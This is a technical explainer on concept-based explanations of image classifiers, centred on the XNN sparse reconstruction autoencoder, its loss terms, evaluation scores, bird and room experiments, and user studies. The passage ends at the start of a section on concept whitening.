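# Explaining neural network decisions with a few disentangled concepts

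## Explaining a decision through concepts in a hidden layer

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a score, called a logit, for each class it has learned to tell apart. The hidden layers between the pixels and the logits each compute a list of unlabelled numbers, called an activation vector, from the previous layer's output. Concept-based explanation translates the activation vector of one hidden layer into a small set of concepts that a person could recognise, such as "red patch" or "dotted plumage", and shows how much each concept raised or lowered the logit of a given class.

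### What a heatmap leaves out

A more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it mattered to the logit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, an American woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This is useful, because if it had highlighted the branch instead, one would suspect a shortcut. But it doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape, or both mattered, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other bird species don't help much either, since they nearly always highlight the head or upper body.

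Achtibat and colleagues then split the same explanation among hidden units, each of which is one entry of the activation vector. Some units responded to dots, and their relevance lay over the torso. Another responded to elongated dots and stripes on the wings. Two more, one for red spots and one for black eyes, both had their relevance on the head, so that one region counted for two reasons. The dotted texture mattered most when relevance was summed over the whole image, even though the heatmap draws the eye to the head. The torso probably stands out less because relevance spread thinly over it looks faint at each pixel, even where the total is large.

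Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people benefit from the extra detail. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from explanations alone whether the border had affected a prediction. With the concept explanations, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it was real and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it was not. The figures for two heatmap methods were lower, at 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients users performed close to chance but reported the highest confidence, while the concept explanations scored lowest on perceived clarity. Participants knew beforehand which artefact to look for, so the study provides little evidence about finding a fault that nobody suspects. *From Heatmaps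 to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a similar trade-off in user studies of another alternative to the single heatmap, where graphs of several plausible explanations improved understanding but took longer to read.

### From pixels to a logit in two steps

Let $x$ be the image, $z = f(x)$ the activation vector at a chosen layer, and $y = g(z)$ the logit. Any network with hidden layers can be split this way. A concept explanation describes $z$ in new terms, which form the explanation space, and then uses them to explain $y$. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images until recently, a layer holds a grid of activation vectors, one for each position in the image. The values of one unit across the grid form its activation map.

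Pixels are poorly suited to explaining a decision because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast images with medical tables, where a variable such as age or number of past strokes is meaningful by itself. Using only a few pixels would not make a classifier easier to understand. The same pixel position can also show a beak in one photograph and sky in another, whereas a hidden unit applies the same rule to every image, so what one learns about it carries over. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) similarly distinguishes heatmaps, which describe one input and give no insight into the network's internal encodings, from concept methods, which tie a concept to internal features once for all inputs.

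The choice of layer strongly affects the explanation. Early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, while detectors for objects and their parts appear in late ones. A late layer also makes $g$ simpler. If the chosen layer is the last hidden one, $g$ is often just a weighted sum, and the second half of the explanation becomes simple arithmetic. But more of the reasoning then happens inside $f$, where the explanation doesn't show it. "It has a flicker's head" is a convenient concept for recognising flickers, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises a flicker's head.

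### Why single units make poor concepts

The obvious candidates for concepts are the units themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes what a good one would look like in a language model. The unit would have a large value wherever the word "blue" occurs and a value near zero elsewhere, and changing that value would move the output towards or away from blue things.

In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, set out to count such units in image classifiers. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled regions with hundreds of objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, and added eleven colour names automatically. For each unit $k$ they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, and kept the region above the threshold as a mask $M_k$. They compared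 that mask with the labelled region $L_c$ of every concept $c$ by intersection over union, adding up areas over the whole collection:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

If a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the "dog" regions cover 800, and 300 pixels lie in both, the score is 300/1,500, or 0.2. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector at the lenient threshold of 0.04 or higher, and when several concepts met it, they kept only the highest-scoring one. Among units that people could interpret at all, human raters found 71% of the resulting labels descriptive in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%.

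Their most interesting experiment tested whether individual units match human concepts better than random directions do. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the activation vectors by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that each new coordinate mixed all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because if $g$ is the rest of the network, computing $g(Q^{\top}r)$ from the rotated vector $r = Qz$ returns exactly the original outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Units therefore match human concepts far better than random directions do, and accuracy alone can't explain the difference, since the rotation leaves it unchanged.

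Random directions are a weak baseline, though, and a method that searches for good directions might do better than the units. One reason to expect this is that many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such units that Dreyer and colleagues found near the output of the classifier ResNet50. One activates strongly on both lipstick and wild boars, and the other on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Network Dissection gives each unit only one label, so it would label the first unit as either lipstick or wild boars and miss the other concept.

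One concept can also spread over several units. Achtibat and colleagues found a cluster of units in the classifier VGG-16 that all responded to buttons and keys. Merging them would have been a mistake, because units for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a unit for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

In direct comparisons, people found learned directions easier to interpret than individual units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three experiments with 481 participants. Participants had to recognise the common pattern in the images that most activated a unit or a learned direction, then pick it out in new images. They did better with learned directions in both ResNet50 and VGG16, by a wider margin in deeper layers. Dey (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice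 Completeness and Interpretability*, found that for networks like AlexNet, even principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than units.

The case against units is weaker than it looked a year ago. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic units, many of which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. It reports that after ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, 99–100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most units in a language model have a single role or one that dominates, though some are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026)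 reports that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and most of this evidence comes from language models, whereas the participants in Colin and colleagues' study looked at ordinary image classifiers. Even if the units were perfectly clean, an explanation might need too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about 200 units to account almost fully for how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). That is very few for a model with eight billion weights, but still far too many for a person to hold in mind. The number may also grow with scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units a model must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict text almost as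 well as before. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### Dividing a logit among concepts

Attribution methods divide an output score among inputs, units or concepts. The division is easy when the read-out is linear. Suppose a hidden layer has two units and the flicker logit is $y = 3z_1 - z_2$. A method has learned two concept directions, $(1, 1)$ for dotted plumage and $(1, -1)$ for a red patch. A photograph with activation vector $(4, 2)$ then has the code $(3, 1)$, because $3(1,1) + 1(1,-1) = (4,2)$. Raising the dots coefficient by 1 adds $3 - 1 = 2$ to the logit, and raising the red coefficient by 1 adds $3 + 1 = 4$. The dots therefore contribute $3 \times 2 = 6$ and the red patch $1 \times 4 = 4$, which sum to the logit of 10.

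Dividing the same logit between the two units gives 12 and −2. In this division, the second unit counts against the flicker, although neither concept does. Both divisions are arithmetically correct. They differ because the second unit's activation rises with dots and falls with red, so its contribution combines the effects of both concepts.

The result also depends on what the photograph is compared with, which above was a code of zero. Suppose the average photograph has the code $(2, 1)$ and hence a logit of 8. Compared with that average, the dots account for the whole difference of 2 in the logit, and the red patch accounts for none of it because this bird is no redder than average.

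Real networks are not linear between the hidden layer and the logit, and attribution methods differ mostly in how they handle this. Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline to the actual values in small steps, averages the slope of the logit over those steps, and multiplies it by the difference between the actual values and the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the basis of the flicker analysis, works backwards from the output and splits the relevance of each unit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If two inputs supplied 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. Arora and colleagues used a related method, RelP, which freezes the non-linear parts of the network at their current values and treats the rest as linear. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of Integrated Gradients, and picked out better sets of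 units in almost every setting.

Dividing a logit among concepts sometimes requires a convention. If a logit is the product of two concepts with values 2 and 3, removing either one removes all 6 points, so there is no natural way to split them. RelP halves the slope at such products, which gives each concept 3. The fact that shares add up to the logit doesn't show that they are meaningful, since giving every concept an equal share would also make them add up. To test whether the shares are meaningful, researchers keep the chosen units or concepts, set everything else to its average value, and measure how much of the original score remains. Arora and colleagues express this as a ratio called faithfulness. If the full network scores 5, a network with everything averaged out scores 1, and the network with only the chosen units kept scores 4.6, the faithfulness is $(4.6 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.9$.

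### Faithfulness, disentanglement and sparsity

In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) looked for a few concepts that could be used to reconstruct the network's own prediction and were nearly orthogonal to one another. Later methods repeat these requirements under the names of sparsity, faithfulness and disentanglement. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes. Sparsity and disentanglement each refer to several different properties.

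Two concepts may count as disentangled because they are uncorrelated over many images, because they occupy different regions of one image, or because each matches exactly one known factor, such as colour or shape. In the flicker photograph, the red spot and the black eye are both on the head, so they are not spatially separate, but cats and dogs also have black eyes without a red spot. A car's wheels and windscreen occupy different regions of an image but nearly always appear together in the data. Uncorrelated concepts may also fail to match known factors. In the two-unit example, $z_1$ is dots plus red and $z_2$ is dots minus red. If dots and red vary independently and by the same amount, the two units are uncorrelated, but each still mixes dots and red. Even a concept trained to match a label can carry information about other things, a fault known as concept leakage.

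Sparsity can refer to the number of concepts in the dictionary (the full set a method has learned), the number active on one input, or the number used in one decision. A dictionary of 10,000 concepts may have 30 active on a given photograph, with five of them accounting for nearly all of the flicker logit. Whether this explanation counts as sparse depends on which of the three numbers one reports.

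Optimising these quantities does not guarantee a good explanation. A second photograph with the code $(5, 0)$, a bird with strong dots and no red, illustrates the problem.

| | Dots | Red patch | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 3 | 1 | 6 + 4 | 10 |
| Photograph B | 5 | 0 | 10 + 0 | 10 |

A single concept, the logit itself, could replace both concepts and reproduce the network's score exactly on every image. It is as sparse as possible in all three senses, and it also passes two of the tests of disentanglement because there is no second concept for it to correlate or overlap with. But it explains the flicker score of 10 for both birds only by restating it, a failure that only a comparison with factors people recognise reveals. Using "red patch" alone has the opposite problem. It is a clear concept and a sparse explanation, but it accounts for only 4 of the 10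 points in photograph A and none in photograph B. Keeping every unit of the layer is also faithful, but it leaves the reader with all the mixtures.

### Where the concepts come from

Some methods look for concepts in a trained network, and others build concepts into the network during training. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys both and describes the concept activation vector as the standard example of the first kind. To find the vector for "stripes", one trains a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of images with stripes from those of images without, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Moving the activation vector of a zebra photograph slightly along this direction shows whether stripes raise the zebra score. A concept bottleneck model, which is of the second kind, has a layer in which each unit stands for one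 named concept, such as wing colour, and the final classifier receives only the values of that layer.

Searching for concepts after training leaves the network unchanged, but a classifier may pick up a pattern that only correlates with the concept and that the network never uses. In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction has to pass through the concept units, but this requires a different network and, in the original version, concept labels for the training images.

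Both of these examples need labels for concepts chosen beforehand, and a network may rely on something that is not on the list. Methods without labels find directions from the activations alone, either in a finished network or during training. A person then has to name the directions, usually by looking at example images, and can choose the wrong name even when the direction is sound. Achtibat and colleagues examined units in VGG-16 that responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe. The images with the highest activation suggested that the concept was "white strokes". The images in which the units had mattered most to a prediction narrowed this down to white strokes in written characters, and revealed similar watermarks in classes as different as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". One of these units also helped the network to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

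## The sparse reconstruction autoencoder: five features for one class

The Explanation Neural Network (XNN), which Qi and colleagues first presented in 2017, was an early attempt to learn concepts from a trained network without labels. It compresses a hidden layer of 4,096 units into about five features and rebuilds the logit of one class as a weighted sum of them. The approach is modeled on dictionary definitions, which define a bird by its feathers, wings and beak. In a photograph of a European goldfinch, one feature's heatmap highlighted the golden feathers, and that feature contributed 63.1 to the logit. Another feature, highlighting the red forehead, contributed 15.2. People named these features "golden feathers" and "red forehead" after looking at the heatmaps.

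The sparse reconstruction autoencoder deliberately does without concept labels. A network that detects early-stage cancer may rely on patterns that doctors have not yet named, and a method restricted to a list of known concepts could not show them.

Qi and colleagues tested 30 bird species in an early version of the paper. The third version, which has the text of the 2021 journal article, covers all 200 species and adds a user study. The results below come from the third version, except for one masking test.

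### The three terms of the loss

The XNN has an encoder, a read-out and a decoder. The encoder is a small neural network that turns the activation vector $z$ into $n$ features $e_1, \dots, e_n$ by way of two hidden layers with 800 and 100 units. The read-out is the weighted sum $\tilde y = v_1 e_1 + \dots + v_n e_n$, so feature $l$ contributes exactly $v_l e_l$ to the rebuilt logit. The decoder tries to restore $z$ from the features. The original network stays as it was. Qi and colleagues call this design a sparse reconstruction autoencoder, an autoencoder being a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Training minimises

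$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\tilde y^{(i)}-y^{(i)}\big)^2 \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log(1+qQ_k) \;+\; \eta\,\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{l\neq m}\cos^2(e_l,e_m)$$

over $M$ training images. Here $d$ is the number of units in the layer, $Q_k$ is the mean squared error with which the decoder restores unit $k$, and $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the balance between the terms.

The first term makes the rebuilt logit match the real one. By itself, it allows a single feature to equal the logit, which explains nothing. Something close to this happened when Qi and colleagues trained a network without a decoder. Of its three features, the first two had very similar heatmaps and only one counted in favour of the class.

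The second term prevents this, because a decoder can't reconstruct a whole layer well from the logit alone. The two flicker photographs with the activation vectors $(4, 2)$ and $(5, 5)$ both had a logit of 10. A decoder that receives only the number 10 must return the same vector for both, and the best such vector is their average, $(4.5, 3.5)$. A more accurate reconstruction requires a second feature whose value differs between the two photographs.

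Restoring all 4,096 units would go too far in the other direction. The layer serves 200 species, so five features summarising all of it would use most of their capacity on things unrelated to goldfinches. The loss therefore uses a logarithm of the errors. Suppose a layer has two units, and the features can either restore both moderately well, with squared errors of 2 and 2, or restore the first perfectly and ignore the second, with squared errors of 0 and 4. The mean squared error is 2 in both cases. With $q = 1$, the log penalty is $\tfrac12(\ln 3 + \ln 3) = 1.10$ for the even split and $\tfrac12(\ln 1 + \ln 5) = 0.80$ for the uneven one. Ignoring the second unit gives a lower penalty until its error reaches 8, twice the total error of the even split. With $q = 10$, the threshold rises to 44.

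The penalty has this effect because its slope, $q/(1+qQ)$, shrinks as the error $Q$ grows. For $q = 1$, the slope falls from 1 at an error of 0 to 0.1 at an error of 9. A small improvement to a unit that is almost right therefore lowers the loss ten times as much as the same improvement to a unit that is far off, so training leaves the far-off units with large errors.

"Sparse" here refers to how many of the layer's units the decoder reconstructs. The loss does not limit how many features are active on an image, so all five can be active at once. Sparse autoencoders in today's sense have many concepts and keep only a few active at a time.

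The second term favours whichever units are easiest to restore from the features, whether or not those units matter to the class. Its link to the class is indirect, because the same features also have to predict the logit. Qi and colleagues argue that using the features for both tasks packs as much relevant and varied information into them as possible.

The third term, the pull-away term, keeps the features from duplicating one another. It penalises the squared cosine between every two features, where each feature is a list of its values over all training images. If one feature has the values $(3, 0, 1)$ on three images and another has $(0, 2, 1)$, their cosine is 0.14 and the penalty is 0.02. If the second is instead twice the first, $(6, 0, 2)$, the penalty is 1.

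Unlike a correlation, a cosine does not subtract the average. The values $(5, 5, 3, 3)$ and $(5, 3, 5, 3)$ are uncorrelated, yet their cosine is 0.94. The term also conflicts somewhat with faithfulness, because two features that are both evidence for a goldfinch should be high on goldfinches and low on other birds, which gives them a large cosine.

Even at zero, the pull-away term does not determine which features the XNN finds. The sum and difference of "dots" and "red patch" can be just as orthogonal as the two concepts themselves, as with the two units in the flicker example. The read-out can combine the sum and difference into the same logit, and the decoder can undo the mixing before it restores the layer. The loss is therefore the same for the clean and mixed features, unless a non-linearity at the feature layer rules out one of them.

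### Scoring the features

Qi and colleagues wanted scores they could compute without human judges, because tuning a method means comparing thousands of settings. They measured faithfulness in two ways. The regression score is the average absolute difference between the real logit and the rebuilt one. For the classification score, they replaced the explained class's logit with the rebuilt one, left the other logits unchanged, and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same.

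The other scores use heatmaps, one for each feature, which show the pixels that a feature responds to. For orthogonality, Qi and colleagues computed the matrix $P$ of correlations between the heatmaps of the $n$ features and defined

$$O_1 = \lVert P\rVert_F - \sqrt{n}, \qquad O_2 = -\ln\det P,$$

where $\lVert P\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Both scores are 0 when the heatmaps are uncorrelated, and higher is worse. For two features with a correlation of 0.5,

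$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad O_1=\sqrt{2.5}-\sqrt{2}=0.17,\qquad O_2=-\ln 0.75=0.29.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, $O_1$ is 0.49 and $O_2$ is 1.66. For two identical heatmaps, $O_1$ rises only to 0.59 while $O_2$ becomes infinite, so $O_2$ is better for detecting duplicates.

$O_1$ and $O_2$ measure disentanglement by whether two features' heatmaps cover different regions, whereas the pull-away term used in training encourages the features to respond to different images. The flicker's red spot and black eye could respond to different images and still have overlapping heatmaps.

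Locality measures how many parts of the bird a feature covers. The photographs come from CUB, a dataset where people marked up to 15 parts of each bird, such as the beak, crown and wing, with one point each. Qi and colleagues assigned every pixel in the box around the bird to the nearest point, gave less weight to pixels farther away, and counted everything outside the box as a sixteenth part called context. Averaging over images gives the share $s_p$ of a feature's heatmap that falls on part $p$, and the locality is the entropy $H = -\sum_p s_p \ln s_p$. A feature with half its heatmap on the crown and a quarter each on the beak and forehead has $H = 1.04$. A heatmap spread equally over $e^H$ parts would have the same entropy, so this feature effectively covers 2.8 parts.

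Because the averaging comes first, a feature that covers the head in half the photographs and the wing in the other half scores the same as one that always covers both. A feature therefore scores better on locality if it is consistent as well as compact.

### Results on birds

Qi and colleagues applied the XNN to a version of the image classifier VGG19 fine-tuned on CUB. They attached it to the first fully connected layer and trained a separate XNN for each species, on 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of others. Five features were enough. When they allowed more, the extra ones received a weight of zero.

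They compared the XNN with four other ways of getting a few features, and with a single heatmap of the logit:

- a network with the faithfulness term but no decoder
- a stacked autoencoder, which has the faithfulness term and tries to restore every unit (the paper's tables abbreviate it "SAE", but it is not a sparse autoencoder)
- a plain autoencoder, which only restores the layer and ignores the logit
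- the Lasso, a linear method that selects a few of the original units

The table gives averages over all 200 species, on test photographs for the two faithfulness scores. The effective number of parts is $e^H$.

| Method | Error in the logit | Predictions unchanged | $O_1$ | $O_2$ | Locality | Effective parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.17 | 99.99% | 0.66 | 2.43 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| No decoder | 0.13 | 100.0% | 0.98 | 4.91 | 2.44 | 11.4 |
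| Stacked autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.98% | 0.88 | 3.51 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| Plain autoencoder | 4.00 | 69.28% | 0.63 | 2.39 | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.53% | 1.21 | 3.99 | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| Single heatmap | – | – | – | – | 2.57 | 13.0 |
| Original 4,096 units | – | – | – | – | 1.97 | 7.2 |

Logits in this network usually lie between 0 and 50, so an error of 0.17 is small. But the test set for each species held only 8 to 10 photographs of that species and 2,000 of others, so the averages mostly describe birds the XNN was not built to explain. A later paper by the same group, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), reported accuracy separately for twelve species after replacing the network's score with the XNN's. Accuracy was unchanged for eleven species and rose from 94.7% to 96.5% for the twelfth, the green jay.

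The plain autoencoder had slightly more orthogonal heatmaps than the XNN, but it changed the prediction for nearly a third of the images, because without the faithfulness term nothing ties its features to the class. The network with no decoder was the most faithful and had the most overlapping heatmaps of the neural methods. If all five heatmaps overlapped equally, the XNN's $O_1$ would correspond to a correlation of about 0.41 between any two of them, compared with 0.52 for the network without a decoder. The decoder and the pull-away term therefore reduced the overlap, but much of it remained. No comparison removes the pull-away term alone, so its share of the reduction is unclear.

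The Lasso has the worst $O_1$, but the comparison is unfair because it selected about eight units per species, and $O_1$ grows with the number of features even when the correlations stay the same. Its poor faithfulness is a more serious problem, and selecting more units did not solve it. On 30 of the species, 232 selected units still left an error of 1.03. Qi and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to explain the logit with a few of the original units. The Lasso's error is probably due in part to its linearity. VGG19 has more non-linear layers between this one and the logit, which the XNN's encoder can approximate but a weighted sum of units can't.

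On locality, the XNN's features cover an effective 7 parts, down from 13 for the single heatmap. That is a clear improvement, but seven parts out of 16 is still much broader than a concept like "red forehead". *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the group's retrospective on its own work, reports that the paper's reviewers objected to this number. The group replies that six of the 15 marked parts lie on the head, so a slightly blurred heatmap of the beak also counts as eye, crown and forehead. This is plausible, and it makes the score useful for comparing methods but a poor measure of how pure a feature is. The average original unit also covers 7.2 parts, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign that the XNN is close to the limit of what this layer can separate.

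### Results on rooms

The second experiment used a VGG16 network and Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Qi and colleagues explained the network's decisions about ten kinds of room, again with five features each, and measured locality over 173 categories of labelled objects.

| Method | Error in the logit | Predictions unchanged | $O_1$ | $O_2$ | Locality | Effective objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
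| XNN | 1.03 | 94.8% | 0.23 | 0.56 | 2.72 | 15.2 |
| No decoder | 0.87 | 94.9% | 0.35 | 0.89 | 2.78 | 16.0 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 1.55 | 93.3% | 0.46 | 1.08 | 2.78 | 16.1 |
| Plain autoencoder | 4.66 | 88.4% | 0.27 | 0.59 | 2.76 | 15.8 |
| Lasso | 4.34 | 88.6% | 0.47 | 0.92 | 2.73 | 15.3 |
| Single heatmap | – | – | – | – | 2.76 | 15.8 |

In the Places experiment, the XNN had the least overlap of any method, but it changed about one prediction in twenty. Its gain in locality almost vanished: an XNN feature covers an effective 15.2 kinds of object, compared with 15.8 for the single heatmap, and five raw units picked by the Lasso do about as well as the XNN. This is partly because of the labels, which count a bed's blanket, pillow and cushion as separate categories, so a feature centered on the bed touches those too. The score is therefore too imprecise to show whether the XNN's features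 are more local than the alternatives.

For kitchens, one feature covered cupboards and kitchenware and another always covered the lamps. For bedrooms, one covered the bed and another covered rectangular shapes such as picture frames and window frames. Qi and colleagues had expected the bed but not the rectangles, and in kitchens they had expected a stove rather than lamps. They did not remove the lamps from a picture to see whether the kitchen score fell.

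They did run a similar test on birds. They blacked out all but the pixels with the strongest response in the heatmaps, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm, and gave the result to the classifier. On 30 species, the classifier was right for 88.0% of the original photographs.

| Pixels kept | XNN heatmaps | Single heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| 1,000 | 83.0% | 82.6% |

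The XNN's advantage is less than one percentage point throughout. In an early version of the paper, Qi and colleagues reported a much larger advantage, 71.2% against 57.9%. That test hid every pixel with less than 1% of the highest response, so the two methods could keep different numbers of pixels, and five heatmaps together probably kept more pixels than a single heatmap. When both methods keep the same number of pixels, the XNN's heatmaps locate the important regions about as well as a single heatmap does, and they also divide those regions among features.

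### What people did with the explanations

For the user study, Qi and colleagues chose two tasks that are hard for non-experts, telling apart four species of gull and telling apart four types of breast cancer cell in microscope images. Each task used a single XNN with seven features for all four classes. Thirty participants sorted batches of ten images into groups, first without explanations, and then with either a single heatmap or the XNN's heatmaps, in random order. A follow-up with 14 other participants tested a single heatmap from a different method, DeepLIFT.

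The score was purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. An image's class was the one the network predicted.

| | Gulls | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56% | 75% |
| Single heatmap (Excitation Backprop) | 62% | 69.6% |
| Single heatmap (DeepLIFT) | 57.8% | 69.2% |
| XNN | 72% | 79% |

People did significantly better with the XNN than with the single heatmap on both tasks. On the cell task, though, the XNN's improvement over no explanation (from 75% to 79%) was not significant, and the single heatmaps appear to have made people do slightly worse. The retrospective attributes this to the task, which people learned so quickly that they soon did almost as well as the network.

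The gull result is more impressive than it looks, because even random grouping gets a fairly high purity score on small batches. Splitting ten images at random into groups of three, three, two and two gives an expected purity of about 54% to 59%, depending on how evenly the batch represents the four species. Participants without explanations were therefore probably guessing, unlike those with the XNN.

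It is less clear whether understanding the features helped the participants. The interface printed each feature's contribution above its heatmap, in red or blue depending on the sign. Two images with similar patterns across the seven contributions are likely to have the same predicted class, so a participant could have sorted the gulls by matching numbers without understanding any of the features.

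Participants also rated the XNN significantly higher than the single heatmap. Such ratings deserve some caution because, as *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports, simple heatmaps in several of the group's studies raised people's trust while leaving their performance unchanged or lowering it. The retrospective also questions the task, since people may get better at sorting gulls without learning how the network sorts them. A better study would show people networks of varying quality and ask them to predict what each one will do.

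### A new network for every class

The XNN's faithfulness scores show that five features are enough to reproduce a logit, but not that the original network computes anything like those features to produce it. The encoder alone has about 3.4 million weights, and it can arrive at the right logit through a different computation.

Because each species has its own XNN, the features also have no common meaning across species. If the goldfinch and the towhee both have a feature for red on the head, nothing connects the two. A person who wants to understand all 200 species therefore has a thousand features to study. Qi and colleagues accept this to keep each explanation short, and suggest breaking large problems into small ones, as they did with the four gulls.

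The method also depends on being attached close to the network's output. Attaching a convolutional version of the XNN to earlier layers of VGG19 raised the test error from 0.17 to 3.95 at the last pooling layer and 10.88 at the first. By the paper's own standard, an XNN that is not faithful no longer explains the network. A trial on handwritten digits had a somewhat lower error of 2.04 and gave a clear explanation of the digit 4. Two vertical lines mattered most for recognising it, followed by a horizontal line in the middle, while horizontal lines at the top and bottom mattered least.

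### Borrowed heatmaps

People see an XNN feature only through its heatmap, which comes from a separate method, excitation backprop. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) defines a unit's relevance as the probability that it wins a contest that starts at the output and moves down layer by layer. Each unit passes its probability to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed through positive weights. Qi and colleagues used a contrastive variant, which cancels the units that win for any target and amplifies those specific to one, as *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) explains.

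Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that restricting the weights to positive values makes each layer act as a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices, they show, tends to send every starting point in the same direction. Suppose each layer has two units and passes three quarters of a unit's relevance straight down and one quarter across. Relevance that starts entirely on the first unit becomes $(0.75, 0.25)$, then $(0.63, 0.38)$, then $(0.56, 0.44)$. Relevance that starts entirely on the second unit gives the mirror image at each step. After three layers, two heatmaps that began with no overlap are almost the same.

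Sixt and colleagues found that, in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, explanations from Excitation Backprop and several related methods did not depend on the weights of the later layers. One method that uses the same rule as Excitation Backprop produced nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) also describes heatmaps from this family of methods that barely change when one randomises the network's weights, although it adds that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations.

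For the XNN, the collapse can't be complete, because the five heatmaps of a bird would then be identical, and their typical correlation is nearer 0.4. But some of the overlap may come from the heatmap method rather than the features, because a heatmap may highlight a strong edge that the feature does not depend on. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, by the Oregon State group, similarly acknowledges that Excitation Backprop was not always reliable, and that one can't credibly explain a whole class without first being able to explain single images. The group later developed new heatmap methods, which it tested by deleting and inserting pixels.

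### Merged concepts and missing names

Male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head and females do not. The first feature of the XNN for this species covered different markings in each sex, the red spot in males and stripes on the head and body in females. The second feature covered the stripes on the body in both sexes.

The retrospective explains why the loss allows this. Suppose feature A is present in half the images of a class and feature B in the other half, and either is enough to recognise the class. A single feature meaning "A or B" then predicts the logit perfectly without violating orthogonality, and it replaces two features with one. The group found such mergers in many of its experiments. They may be hard to avoid, because classifiers often have several ways of recognising the same thing. When the group later searched 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection,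 about 30% had more than one nearly separate region that was sufficient for a confident prediction. A loss that ruled out mergers would need an automatic measure of what a person regards as one thing, and no one had such a measure.

The group therefore turned to people in a naming study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues. Five annotators looked at XNN heatmaps for twelve bird species, without being told which feature each heatmap came from, and sorted them into groups that they could name. The study included only the features that together supplied 90% of the positive evidence for a photograph. These averaged between 1.2 and 2.9 per photograph, depending on the species, so most decisions used fewer than five features.

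For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, often because the heatmap lay on the edge of the picture or on the background. They largely agreed on which heatmaps to leave unnamed, but agreed less on names for the rest. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched two annotators' groups by the heatmaps they shared, the names meant the same thing in 57% of cases, and in 98% one name at least covered part of the other, as "wing" does with "wing and eye".

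Annotators often used several names for the heatmaps of one feature. An annotator's most common name for a feature covered only about half of the heatmaps they had named for it, with averages from 48% to 58% across the five annotators. Some of this reflects how finely people divide a bird, since one person may use "head" where another uses "eye" and "beak". Still, the result suggests that the neat labels in the goldfinch example are not typical, and that readers of an XNN explanation should look at the heatmap for each photograph rather than rely on a fixed name for the feature.

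## Concept whitening: one axis for each labelled concept

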